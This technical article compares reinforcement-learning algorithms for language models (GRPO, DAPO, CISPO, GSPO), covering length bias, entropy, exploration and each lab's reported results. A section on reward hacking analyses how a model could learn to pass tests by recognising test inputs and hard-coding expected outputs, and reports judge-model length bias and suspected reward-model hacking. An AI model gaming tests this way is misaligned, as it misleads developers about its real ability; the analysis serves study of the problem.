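Within one group, DAPO and Dr. GRPO make the same change to GRPO, giving every token the same weight apart from its advantage. DAPO uses this token-level loss so that long responses count for more, which could suggest that it produces longer responses than GRPO, but the Dr. GRPO argument implies the opposite.

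Either can be right, depending on which responses are long. The table shows the weight per token in a group of four responses with advantages of +1 and −1.

| Response | GRPO, GSPO | DAPO, CISPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 400 tokens | +1/1600 | +1/1800 |
| Right, 400 tokens | +1/1600 | +1/1800 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −1/800 | −1/1800 |
| Wrong, 800 tokens | −1/3200 | −1/1800 |

Changing from GRPO's weights to DAPO's weakens the push against the short wrong answer and strengthens the push against the long one, so future responses should be shorter than under GRPO. If the 200-token and 800-token responses are instead right and the other two are wrong, all the signs flip. The change then strengthens the push towards the long right answer, and future responses should be longer than under GRPO.

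Under GRPO, the share of right answers affects whether responses get shorter or longer, even when length is unrelated to correctness. For example, a group of eight might have six right answers and two wrong ones, with half of each at 200 tokens and half at 800. The advantages sum to zero, so the six right answers together push as hard as the two wrong ones. GRPO's total pushes on short right, long right, short wrong and long wrong answers are in the proportion +4, +1, −4 and −1. In a simplified policy that chooses among these four kinds of response, an equal push changes the probability of a common kind more than that of a rare kind. The right answers therefore have the larger effect, and short responses become more common. With two right and six wrong, the wrong answers have the larger effect, and long responses become more common. DAPO's pushes are in the proportion +1, +1, −1 and −1, which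 doesn't change the balance between short and long responses in either case.

A real network doesn't have a separate setting for each kind of response, so this mathematical model predicts the difference between the two losses more reliably than whether either one makes responses longer or shorter. It predicts that GRPO will produce longer responses than DAPO on questions the language model usually fails, and shorter ones on questions it usually solves. An experiment could test this by changing only the averaging and recording the lengths of right and wrong answers separately at each level of difficulty. Tang and colleagues compared the two averages directly.

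### GSPO's length bias

GSPO has the same divisor as GRPO, but in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that GSPO's clipping makes the length bias worse. GSPO drops whole responses, so it removes far more tokens than GRPO. Its lower clipping limit is usually tighter than its upper one, so it drops more wrong responses than right ones. The right responses therefore dominate the update, and among these the divisor favours the short ones. On this account, GSPO should produce shorter responses than GRPO.

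Liu, Yin and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images as well as text, and changed only the loss. Its responses got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. But when they added the DAPO team's published mathematics problems to the training data, responses got longer under GSPO too. They attribute this to the more complex reasoning that those problems need. The training data can therefore reverse the change in length that the objective would otherwise produce.

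Their own algorithm, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term in GSPO by its length, which cancels the divisor. Average lengths on the validation set were:

| Starting model | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 |

Dr. GRPO removed the same divisor, but its wrong answers got shorter, while LUSPO's responses got longer overall. The small groups above show how both can happen, but neither paper reports how length and correctness were related within groups, so this explanation is untested. LUSPO's extra length wasn't necessarily verbosity, since the larger model scored 76.3% with LUSPO and 59.2% with GSPO on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

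GSPO's ratio is a second source of length effects. *ReSPO* (Chen, Ban and Hsieh, 2026) points out that the exponent $1/|o_i|$ makes the correction for out-of-date samples depend on length. If a whole response has become 1.5 times as likely, it has just reached Qwen's upper limit at 1,000 tokens but is far past it at 100. Short right answers may therefore stop contributing to the update earlier than long ones, which would partly offset the bias towards short answers. Short wrong answers may also stop contributing earlier, so the direction of the overall effect on length is again uncertain.

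### Easy and hard questions

The algorithms also differ in how strongly each question affects training. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive an exact expression for this. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses to a question earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The standard deviation of the rewards is

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Let $\bar s_+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the rewarded responses and $\bar s_-$ the average over the others. If we ignore length, clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO's update for the question is

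$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-).$$

The difference in brackets gives the direction of the update, from failed responses towards rewarded ones, and $\sigma$ scales the update. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide the advantage by $\sigma$, so its update has a factor of $\sigma^2$ instead. DAPO, GSPO and CISPO keep GRPO's factor of $\sigma$. DAPO and CISPO also use dynamic sampling to replace groups in which $\sigma$ is zero.

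Questions of medium difficulty have the most influence under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, but easy and hard ones have relatively more under GRPO, which divides by $\sigma$. In a group of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.5 when four responses succeed and 0.33 when one does. A question with one success therefore has 66% of the influence of an evenly split one under GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO. This reconciles two papers that seem to contradict each other. Liu, Chen and colleagues say that dividing by $\sigma$ gives very easy and very hard questions too much weight, while Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, say that GRPO concentrates on questions of medium difficulty.

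Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect with Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems for which a Llama model's success rates are known. With very large groups, problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would receive 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%. The simulation used a single adjustable number for each problem in place of a language model, so it confirms the formula but is little evidence of how trained models behave.

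If the policy solves a question with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ responses in a group get the same reward is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. On Big-Math, this comes to 44% of groups of eight. DAPO and CISPO replace these groups, so more of the easy questions drop out as the model improves, and the remaining training questions get harder. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the average length of training responses should rise faster under DAPO and CISPO even if the loss has no length bias.

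### Exploration and words like "wait"

Rare tokens reach the clipping limits first because their probabilities change proportionally more. The network computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If an update raises one token's score by 0.2, the ratio is 1.22 for a token that started at 1% and only 1.02 for one that started at 90%. *CE-GPPO* confirmed this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics and code, where most tokens outside the limits were improbable.

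Words that start a self-correction are often rare because most sentences continue the current line of reasoning. MiniMax's examples include "Wait", and *DISPO* (Karaman, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) adds "but", "aha" and "since". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1-Zero often writes "wait" or "alternatively" when it reconsiders. If such words help produce right answers, they should spread most slowly under GRPO with limits of 0.2, slightly faster under DAPO and fastest under CISPO. GRPO with DeepSeek's clip value of 10 should be close to CISPO. Under GSPO, their spread depends on how often whole responses stay within the limits. All these differences should disappear if the trainer makes only one update per batch.

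The prediction is hard to test. Liu, Chen and colleagues left "wait" out of their list of self-reflection keywords because it produced too many false positives. They also found self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base before any reinforcement learning, and its wording differed between model families. Qwen2.5 models often wrote "re-evaluate" and "verify again", DeepSeek models never did, and Llama models tended to use "think again". Much of this vocabulary therefore comes from the base model, and an algorithm can only make parts of it more or less common. More self-correction also may not improve accuracy. For nearly half of the questions they examined, R1-Zero's responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

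Clipping should also affect *entropy*, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the possible next tokens. *CE-GPPO* uses the approximation

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a),\ \pi(a)\,A(a)\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, $\eta$ the learning rate and $a$ a possible next token. Entropy falls when training rewards tokens that are already likely, and also when it penalises unlikely ones. It rises when training rewards unlikely tokens or penalises likely ones. GRPO's upper limit removes rewarded rare tokens, so it should speed up entropy collapse. DAPO's higher limit lets some of them back in. The lower limit removes penalised rare tokens and has the opposite effect, slowing the loss of entropy.

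CISPO keeps both rewarded and penalised rare tokens, so the formula doesn't clearly show whether entropy will rise or fall. When Karaman and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, entropy fell throughout CISPO training and rose under DAPO, even though CISPO might be expected to preserve more entropy because it keeps words like "wait". Their CISPO had no lower limit and an upper limit of 101, which they chose themselves. With those settings, the practical difference from DAPO's clipping is that CISPO also keeps rewarded tokens above DAPO's upper limit and penalised tokens below its lower limit. Only the penalised tokens should reduce entropy, so they are the most likely cause of the fall.

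Karaman and colleagues also showed that how an algorithm treats wrong answers can greatly change response length. In their own algorithm, a relative of CISPO, they stopped the weights of tokens in wrong answers from rising above 1, and the model produced long repetitions. When they stopped those weights from falling below 1, response length dropped towards zero. Both failures occurred with a token-level loss, so a sudden change in length isn't necessarily due to how the loss averages tokens.

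Yu and colleagues identify a limit on exploration that all four algorithms share. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so an update doesn't directly change the probability of a response that the policy didn't sample. That probability can change only through parameters the response shares with the sampled ones. The researchers tested the effect of this balance by scaling the advantages of right answers while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Multiplying them by ten made entropy fall faster than under GRPO, and dividing them by ten made entropy rise, although training could then become unstable. If GSPO's clipping leaves right answers dominant, as Liu, Yin and colleagues say, GSPO should lose variety faster than GRPO.

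### Reward hacking: the same incentive at different speeds

Suppose a programming task has two accepted responses. One solves the problem, and the other recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Both get a reward of 1 and therefore the same advantage. The rest of each algorithm's formula uses only token probabilities and lengths, and none of these shows whether the program really works. If the checker accepts every correct response, the quantity that training raises is

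$$P(\text{accepted})=P(\text{correct})+P(\text{wrong but accepted}).$$

Bay and Yearick show that, for large groups, dividing by $\sigma$ changes the objective from the success rate $p$ to $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Both are highest when the checker accepts every response, so the change affects how training proceeds but not its goal.

DAPO and CISPO are a partial exception because their length penalty changes the reward. With DAPO's settings, an honest solution of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5 and a short exploit scores 1. The penalty therefore adds an incentive to cheat on tasks that need very long solutions, although it would discourage exploits that require very long responses.

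The algorithms can still change how quickly an exploit spreads. For example, an exploit might depend on one token in a 200-token response, and that token might start with a probability of 0.1%. If the other probabilities stay the same and each batch raises the token's probability as far as the clip allows, the probability reaches 50% after the following number of batches.

| Algorithm | Largest increase per batch | Batches |
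|---|---|---|
| GSPO, upper limit 1.0004 | 1.08 times | 78 |
| GRPO, limit 1.2 | 1.2 times | 35 |
| DAPO, limit 1.28 | 1.28 times | 26 |
| GRPO, limit 11 | 11 times | 3 |
| CISPO | No fixed maximum | Depends on the learning rate |

These figures are rough, since an update can overshoot the limit or the learning rate may be too low to reach it. They apply equally to a rare token that leads to an honest solution, so an algorithm that explores more should find both good methods and exploits sooner.

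GRPO and GSPO divide each response's loss by its length. If an exploit is a quarter as long as an honest solution, they give each of its tokens four times the weight, while DAPO and CISPO weight tokens in both responses equally. Before clipping, GRPO and GSPO should therefore favour short exploits, such as hard-coded answers, and slow the learning of exploits that pad the response to impress a judge model.

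Dividing by $\sigma$ also reinforces rare exploits more strongly. If only one response in eight succeeds, and it does so by cheating, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 1 for each success in an evenly split group. All four algorithms divide by $\sigma$, so this effect distinguishes them from Dr. GRPO but not from one another.

### When speed changes the outcome

Even if algorithms change only the speed of hacking, they can produce models that behave differently, because real runs stop before the policy has found and fully learned the exploit. An exploit might start at odds of 1 to 1,000, with the odds growing by 10% per step under one algorithm and 15% under another. After 50 steps, the first model uses the exploit in about 10% of its responses and the second in about 52%. After 100 steps, the figures are 93% and 99.9%. An experimenter who stops at step 50 would find a large difference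 in behaviour, even though both algorithms give the model the same incentive.

Limited exploration can have a similar effect. DeepSeek used rounds of 8,192 responses for R1. At that size, an exploit that appears once in 100,000 responses has about an 8% chance of appearing in a given round and is almost certain to appear within 100 rounds. One that appears once in a billion responses has less than a 0.1% chance of appearing in 100 rounds. A large run will therefore produce moderately rare exploits under any of the algorithms, but whether it produces very rare ones depends partly on how much variety the algorithm preserves.

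The order in which the policy discovers solutions also matters. Once every response to a question earns a reward of 1, training on that question stops. If the policy got there with one exploit, that question no longer trains it towards a different exploit or an honest solution. Two runs with the same algorithm could therefore end up with different exploits because of chance events early in training, so a fair comparison of algorithms needs several runs of each.

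The KL penalty can influence which of several successful methods the policy uses. Liu, Chen and colleagues explain why many developers drop it: the penalty keeps the policy close to the responses on which a learned reward model is accurate, and a rule-based checker doesn't have this weakness. The explanation no longer works if the rule has a loophole. In the textbook form of the penalised objective, the best policy is

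$$\pi^*(o\mid q)\propto\pi_\text{ref}(o\mid q)\,\exp\big(r(o)/\beta\big).$$

With a KL penalty, two responses with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. If honest solutions were 200 times as common as exploits there, that ratio remains. Without the penalty, any mixture of the two earns the full reward, so the policy's final mixture depends on the course of training.

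The KL penalty gives much less protection on questions that the model can't solve honestly. With the $\beta$ of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the exponential weights an accepted response about 70 billion times as heavily as a rejected one, enough to make almost any exploit dominant. Real runs follow this formula only loosely, because GRPO averages its penalty over tokens and DeepSeek kept updating R1's reference model. These effects of stopping early, sampling and the KL penalty are deduced from the formulas. Testing them would require runs that start from the same model, use the same flawed reward, and record when each exploit first appears and how common it is at the end.

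## What each lab reported when it introduced its algorithm

DeepSeek, ByteDance, MiniMax and Qwen published their main experiments with GRPO, DAPO, CISPO and GSPO, respectively, during 2025. Each lab wanted to make training cheaper, faster or more stable. They discussed response length, style and reward hacking only incidentally, sometimes in a single sentence or graph.

### DeepSeek: GRPO and R1

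DeepSeek designed GRPO to avoid the memory and computation that PPO's value model requires. It later compared the two algorithms' accuracy, and nothing else, on MATH problems, using a 16-billion-parameter *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The result depended on one PPO setting, λ, which controls how much PPO relies on the value model's predictions partway through a response. With λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but at 1.0 it did nearly as well. *DeepSeek-R1* presents GRPO as the more practical choice because it needs less tuning and less memory.

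The best-known experiment with GRPO is R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave equal weight to rewards for a correct final answer and for the use of tags around the reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote among several answers raised it to 86.7%. Responses grew steadily longer, although the reward had no term for length. DeepSeek concludes that the model learned to solve problems by reasoning for longer. Part of the growth also depended on the maximum response length, which DeepSeek doubled from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

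DeepSeek also tracked self-correction by counting ten words that three experts had chosen, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The count rose five- to seven-fold during training. But Liu, Chen and colleagues found that R1-Zero's responses were about eight times as long as the base model's. If DeepSeek counted these words per response, the added length alone could explain the rise.

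The word "wait", by contrast, was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Steady growth in length would not produce such spikes, so they are better evidence of a change in style. However, they came close to the step at which DeepSeek raised the length limit. DeepSeek did not repeat the run with another algorithm, so it is unclear whether PPO would have produced the same pattern.

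R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning. DeepSeek suspects the base model's training data, which were mostly in those two languages. For R1, the version it developed for general use, it added a *language consistency reward*:

$$R_\text{language}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the reasoning}}.$$

To test this reward, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The language of the model's reasoning became less and less consistent without the reward, but adding this term was enough to keep consistency stable. Accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same with the reward, and accuracy in programming fell slightly.

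Much of R1's style also came from examples. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of reasoning texts in a conversational, first-person voice. Human annotators had rewritten some of R1-Zero's reasoning in this voice, and a language model then produced more texts in the same style. As a result, R1 often writes "I", while R1-Zero tends to write "we" or use no first-person pronoun. DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid reasoning mainly reflects these engineering choices. Someone comparing R1's prose with that of another lab's model could easily mistake the effect of these examples for an effect of GRPO.

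DeepSeek lists overthinking on simple questions among R1's limitations. In its test on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, with fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. For a sum such as 1 + 1, R1 tends to use fewer than 100 tokens, but this may be because DeepSeek included short answers to such sums in its fine-tuning examples.

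DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them during large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computation. But rules can't score helpfulness, so the last stage of R1's training included a learned reward model for it. To keep length from influencing this model, DeepSeek trained it on preferred and rejected answers of similar length and had it score only the final summary of each response, not the reasoning.

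*DeepSeek-R1* still reports a case of what DeepSeek calls reward hacking: the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems from the Codeforces website fell. The evidence is one graph. A helpfulness score doesn't measure competitive programming, so the model may have lost some of that skill without exploiting any flaw in the reward. To address the problem, DeepSeek kept GRPO's formula unchanged and used the learned reward only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

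### ByteDance and Tsinghua: DAPO

The DAPO team began by trying to reproduce DeepSeek's results. DeepSeek had also applied R1-Zero's method to a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and reported 47% on the 2024 AIME. With GRPO on the same base model, the ByteDance and Tsinghua team reached only 30%. They suspected that DeepSeek had left out important details, and they blamed their own low score on entropy collapse (a loss of variety in the responses), noisy rewards and unstable training. They then added their changes one at a time, and *DAPO* gives the score after each:

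| Training setup | AIME 2024 (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 | |
| + truncated responses left out of the loss | 36 | 6 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 | 2 |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41 | 3 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 | 8 |

Of the 20 points gained, 9 came from changing how overlong responses were treated and 8 from changing how questions were selected. The two changes to the core formula, the clipping limit and the loss averaging, added 3 points together, which is less than one problem on the thirty-problem 2024 AIME. Most of DAPO's measured advantage therefore came from components that could be added to GRPO without changing its clipping or loss averaging. The order in which the changes were added may have affected how much each appeared to contribute.

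The full version of DAPO beat DeepSeek's 47% with half as many training steps. The team introduced the soft overlong punishment to make the reward less noisy, after leaving truncated responses out of the loss had already made training much more stable. They did not publish response lengths with and without the punishment, so its effect on verbosity is unknown. The punishment starts at 16,384 tokens, so it doesn't directly discourage a model from using 3,000 tokens on a problem that needs 300.

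*DAPO* reports an "unhealthy" increase in entropy and response length under GRPO's response-level loss, with very long responses often containing gibberish and repeated words. The token-level loss penalizes each token of a long wrong answer more heavily than GRPO's loss does. According to the paper, switching to it made length grow in a healthier way and made training more stable, which mattered more to the team than the extra point of accuracy.

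Clip-Higher addressed the loss of variety under GRPO, where the responses in some groups had become nearly identical. Raising the upper clipping limit increased entropy. The tokens that reached the old limit had an average probability below 0.2, which supports the team's view that the limit mainly kept unlikely tokens from becoming more likely.

The team also reports that the model hardly ever checked its own reasoning early in training and later began to reflect and backtrack. They illustrate this with two solutions, one containing the phrase "wait a moment, let's rethink". They did not count such phrases or compare their frequency under GRPO and DAPO, so the examples don't show whether DAPO's changes affected reasoning style.

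To guard against reward hacking, the team used a rule-based answer check and rewrote the questions so that every answer was an integer, which a program can check more reliably than a formula. One problem originally had the answer $11-2\sqrt6$. The new version asks for $k+m+n$ when the answer has the form $k-m\sqrt n$, which gives 19. The final training reward still often had little correlation with accuracy on held-out problems, which the team attributes to overfitting. This isn't reward hacking if the rewarded answers were correct.

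### MiniMax: CISPO and M1

MiniMax designed CISPO to keep rare words such as "Wait" in the update. It compared CISPO with GRPO and DAPO by training the Qwen2.5-32B base model with each algorithm on the DAPO team's mathematics questions. After the same number of steps, the model trained with CISPO scored higher than the other two on the 2024 AIME. It matched the DAPO model's performance in half the steps.

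Only CISPO's developers justified their algorithm by its effect on reflective words such as "Wait" and "Recheck", but *MiniMax-M1* compares it with other algorithms using just accuracy curves. CISPO may have learned faster because it preserved these words, or because it used gradients from more tokens of every kind. Counting the words in the outputs of models trained with each algorithm would have tested the first explanation directly.

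MiniMax's 16 updates per batch can't fully explain why DAPO's higher clipping limit worked less well for MiniMax, because the DAPO team also made 16. The architecture of MiniMax's model may have contributed. MiniMax found the clipping problem especially pronounced in this model, which combines two kinds of attention (the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one).

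MiniMax then used CISPO to train M1, which has 456 billion parameters and uses 45.9 billion of them for each token. The full reinforcement-learning run took three weeks on 512 GPUs. MiniMax also had to fix a numerical fault. The software that sampled responses and the software that computed updates gave different probabilities for the same tokens, with a correlation of about 0.9, and the reward did not rise. MiniMax raised the precision of the model's output layer, which brought the correlation to about 0.99, and the reward then increased. All four algorithms calculate their ratios from such probabilities, so a lab that missed a fault like this could wrongly blame its algorithm.

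Before applying CISPO, MiniMax fine-tuned M1 on long worked solutions to teach it to reflect, so the model's self-checking did not come from CISPO alone. MiniMax also screened its mathematics questions for easy ways to earn reward, removing true-or-false questions, which a model can often guess, and turning multiple-choice questions into open ones.

### The length bias of M1's judge

M1's correctness reward came from rules and tests for mathematics, logic, programming and software engineering. For about 25,000 other questions, MiniMax used a *generative reward model*, a language model that acts as a judge. On open-ended tasks such as creative writing, this judge compared each response with a reference answer and returned −1, 0 or 1. MiniMax found that the judge rated longer responses higher even when a shorter one was better, so a policy could raise its reward by padding its answers.

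MiniMax first tried to correct the judge before training the policy. It trained the judge on responses of more varied length and quality, added adversarial examples to expose its weaknesses, and refined its architecture. These measures often failed to prevent the bias during reinforcement learning. A judge can seem accurate on a fixed set of answers and still fail during training, because the policy keeps producing new kinds of answers and training reinforces those the judge overrates.

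MiniMax therefore monitored the policy throughout training. If responses grew longer and earned more reward without a gain in task success or depth of reasoning, it recalibrated the judge immediately. It also reshaped, clipped and normalised the rewards to reduce the influence of extreme scores. These measures changed the judge or its scores, and MiniMax does not describe changing how CISPO treats token ratios for this purpose.

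*MiniMax-M1* doesn't report how much longer the responses became or how often the judge needed recalibration, so it's unclear how large the problem was or how well the remedy worked. But the episode suggests that DAPO's length penalty, which CISPO also uses, gives little protection against a biased judge. The penalty applies only near the maximum length, which a padded answer to an ordinary question would rarely reach.

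### Garbled text in longer responses

MiniMax traced the garbled endings of M1's responses at the 80,000-token limit to a different cause, the combination of GRPO's advantage normalisation and the token-level loss.

A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a group has four right answers of 20,000 tokens each, with an advantage of +1, and four wrong answers of 80,000 tokens each, with an advantage of −1. Only the wrong answers continue past token 20,000, so training only pushes down the probability of tokens after that point. These late tokens make up 240,000 of the group's 400,000 tokens, so they carry 60% of the total weight under a token-level loss, compared with 37.5% under a response-level loss. Lowering their probability shifts probability to other tokens, including ones that make no sense in context.

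MiniMax mixed in a response-level loss, lowered CISPO's upper limit, and reduced the separate limit on the size of the whole gradient. To cut off repetitive loops, it stopped a response after 3,000 consecutive tokens that each had a probability above 0.99. It doesn't report separate results for these changes, so it is unclear which helped most. It also reduced the share of synthetic reasoning problems because responses to them often became repetitive, and continued training on these repetitive responses made the model worse.

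The DAPO team adopted the token-level loss to suppress gibberish in long responses, and MiniMax moved partly away from it for the same reason. The two reports are compatible. A stronger penalty on long, bad responses could make them less common when responses are capped at about 20,000 tokens, but at 80,000 tokens the same penalty could build up late in the text, where there were few correct responses to offset it. The best way to average the loss may therefore depend on how long responses are and how much longer the incorrect ones are than the correct ones.

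### Qwen: GSPO

Zheng and colleagues on the Qwen team found that training large models with GRPO could collapse irreversibly. They could not recover a collapsed run by going back to an earlier checkpoint, retuning the clipping limits, allowing longer responses or changing the questions. They attribute the collapse to noise in GRPO's token ratios.

Mixture-of-experts models made the noise worse. After each update, the 48-layer model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base switched roughly 10% of the sub-networks, or *experts*, that it used to process a given response. A token's probability could change sharply because different experts had processed it. GRPO's ratios fluctuated so much that training failed to converge.

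Qwen had previously used a workaround called *Routing Replay*. It recorded which experts the old policy had used for each token and made the current policy use the same ones when computing the ratio. This restored stable training but required extra memory and communication, and it could limit the model's capacity. GSPO trained stably without it. A change of route can greatly alter a single token's probability, but according to Zheng and colleagues, the probability of a whole response does not fluctuate drastically.

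Their main experiment used a fine-tuned version of the same base model. They used Routing Replay for the GRPO baseline and carefully tuned its clipping limits. With the same amount of computation and number of questions, GSPO achieved higher training reward and performed better on the 2024 AIME, the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and Codeforces problems. They present these results as training curves and say that GSPO contributed to the latest Qwen3 models of the time.

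GSPO achieved this despite clipping about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO did, a gap that remained when the team adjusted the clipping limits. Zheng and colleagues take this as further evidence that GRPO's token-level updates are noisy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) offers another explanation, based on training a model of the same type using GSPO's clipping, with and without GSPO's ratio as a weight. The two learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the benefit comes from clipping whole responses.

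The GSPO paper reports no measurements of verbosity, reasoning style or reward hacking. It mentions length mainly as a way to improve performance, since the model kept improving as the team allowed longer responses and used more computation. Zheng and colleagues expect GSPO to tolerate small differences between the sampling and training software, the kind of mismatch that had stopped M1's reward from rising.

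### Baselines and remedies

These experiments can't rank the four algorithms because each lab ran the competing methods itself. The DAPO team set up its own GRPO baseline, MiniMax ran both GRPO and DAPO, and Qwen compared GSPO only with GRPO. A baseline's settings can matter a lot. In DeepSeek's test of PPO, changing λ was enough to bring it almost level with GRPO.

The two GRPO results on Qwen2.5-32B show the same problem. DeepSeek reported 47% and the DAPO team 30%, a difference of 17 points, whereas DAPO's lead over DeepSeek's result was only 3 points. The two teams used different training questions, and their length limits and other settings may also have differed. DeepSeek later disclosed a clipping value of 10 for R1's first stage but did not list one for the Qwen2.5-32B run, so it is unclear whether looser clipping explains DeepSeek's higher score.

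The labs' remedies for unwanted behaviour fall into two groups:

| Problem | Lab | Main remedy | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed languages | DeepSeek | Reward for using the target language | Reward |
| Suspected hacking of the helpfulness model | DeepSeek | Use of that model only in the last 400 steps | Reward |
| Judge's preference for long answers | MiniMax | Monitoring and recalibration of the judge | Reward |
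| Unhealthy growth in length, with gibberish | ByteDance and Tsinghua | Token-level loss | Optimiser |
| Garbled endings at up to 80,000 tokens | MiniMax | Mixed loss averaging and lower limits, with early stopping | Mainly the optimiser |

The labs changed the reward when it favoured the wrong responses or ignored something users cared about, and changed the optimiser when long responses broke down because of how the loss weighted their tokens. This matches the mathematical prediction that all four algorithms reinforce a successful hack, and that how the loss is averaged can affect length even when the reward is correct. But the labs did not report trying a different optimiser against the suspected hacking or the judge's length bias, so their choice of remedy doesn't show that changing the optimiser would have failed.

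## Controlled comparisons where the reward is correct

A team that runs several algorithms from the same starting model, with the same questions and reward, avoids mismatched baselines. In the comparisons below, the reward checks the final answer, sometimes with a bonus for the right format, and nearly all the questions are mathematical. This setup leaves the model little to exploit, so the results concern accuracy, stability, length and style, not reward hacking.

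### Speed and stability at 104 billion parameters

Tang and colleagues ran GRPO, DAPO, CISPO and GSPO on a mixture-of-experts base model that has 104 billion parameters and uses 7.4 billion of them for each token. They used *zero RL*, which means they started reinforcement learning from the pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on worked examples of reasoning. All four runs used the same questions and learning rate, and differed only in how they computed the policy gradient.

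The reward rose fastest under CISPO, then DAPO, then GRPO, which is the order the clipping formulas predict when a trainer makes several updates per batch. Responses also lengthened faster under CISPO and DAPO than under GRPO. Early in training, the model often failed every attempt in a group, leaving no right answer to reinforce. The share of these groups fell much faster under CISPO and DAPO than under GRPO. Tang and colleagues attribute this to how the algorithms treat rare tokens. A base model seldom writes out a derivation step by step, so the tokens that would start one have low probabilities. CISPO and DAPO let those probabilities rise further in each batch than GRPO does.

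The algorithms ranked in the same order for instability, with CISPO the most prone to entropy collapse and unstable training, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. The CISPO result agrees with the run by Karaman and colleagues in which entropy fell throughout training. The DAPO result is surprising because the ByteDance and Tsinghua team raised the upper clipping limit to prevent entropy collapse, and entropy rose in their own experiment.

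GSPO kept entropy high, but its responses barely lengthened, and Tang and colleagues consider it a poor choice for developing reasoning from scratch. Researchers at Meituan had also found shorter responses under GSPO than under GRPO. The high entropy contradicts the prediction that GSPO, because its clipping removes more wrong answers than right ones, should lose variety faster than GRPO.

It is unclear which part of GSPO caused these results. Tang and colleagues credit its response-level loss, but DeepSeek's original version of GRPO has one too. Their GRPO run, however, probably used a token-level loss, because they describe GRPO that way elsewhere in the paper and trained with AReaL, a library whose default GRPO settings leave out the division by length. If so, GSPO was the only one of the four with a response-level loss, and its short responses may come from that loss rather than from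 its whole-response ratio. GRPO and DAPO would also have differed in little except the upper clipping limit.

Tang and colleagues present this comparison as training curves, without final accuracy scores, and don't mention repeating any runs. The ranking is believable because it fits the formulas, but with one run per algorithm, it could still be due to chance.

They chose CISPO for their main training despite its instability and added two safeguards. The first was a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001. Without it, the token probabilities computed by the sampling software and the training software drifted apart, entropy collapsed, and the reward eventually crashed. The second was a new importance ratio, which divided the training software's probability for each token by the sampling software's and so included the mismatch between the two. A run with the standard ratio collapsed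 within about 800 steps. Adding IcePop, which discards tokens when the two probabilities differ too much, delayed the collapse until about step 2,700. Training stayed stable with the new ratio.

Two teams could therefore run the same algorithm and reach opposite conclusions about its stability because of a detail in their software.

### Final accuracy in a short run

Zhou's *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Math Reasoning* compares fourteen algorithms and variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the four algorithms on two of the six mathematics tests and on average.

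| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 19.58 | 19.69 | 38.00 |
| GRPO | 29.27 | 24.69 | 47.83 |
| GSPO | 28.85 | 25.83 | 47.50 |
| CISPO | 28.65 | 25.42 | 46.40 |
| DAPO | 24.69 | 25.94 | 45.68 |

GRPO has the highest average here, although it was the slowest of the three token-level algorithms in the 104-billion-parameter comparison. Tang and colleagues ranked the algorithms by how fast the reward rose, while Zhou ranked them by accuracy at the end of training, and an algorithm that learns faster can still finish with lower accuracy.

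The experiments also differed in ways that would reduce the advantage of CISPO and DAPO. Zhou started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned to reason. Words that open a new line of reasoning should no longer be rare in such a model, so making them more likely would help less.

Zhou limited responses to 8,000 tokens, which left little room for an algorithm that works by lengthening them. Tang and colleagues began with a limit of 4,000 tokens and doubled it every 800 steps until it reached 64,000. Zhou's run ended after 675 steps, before even the first doubling in Tang's schedule, so most of the collapses that Tang and colleagues describe would have come too late for Zhou to observe.

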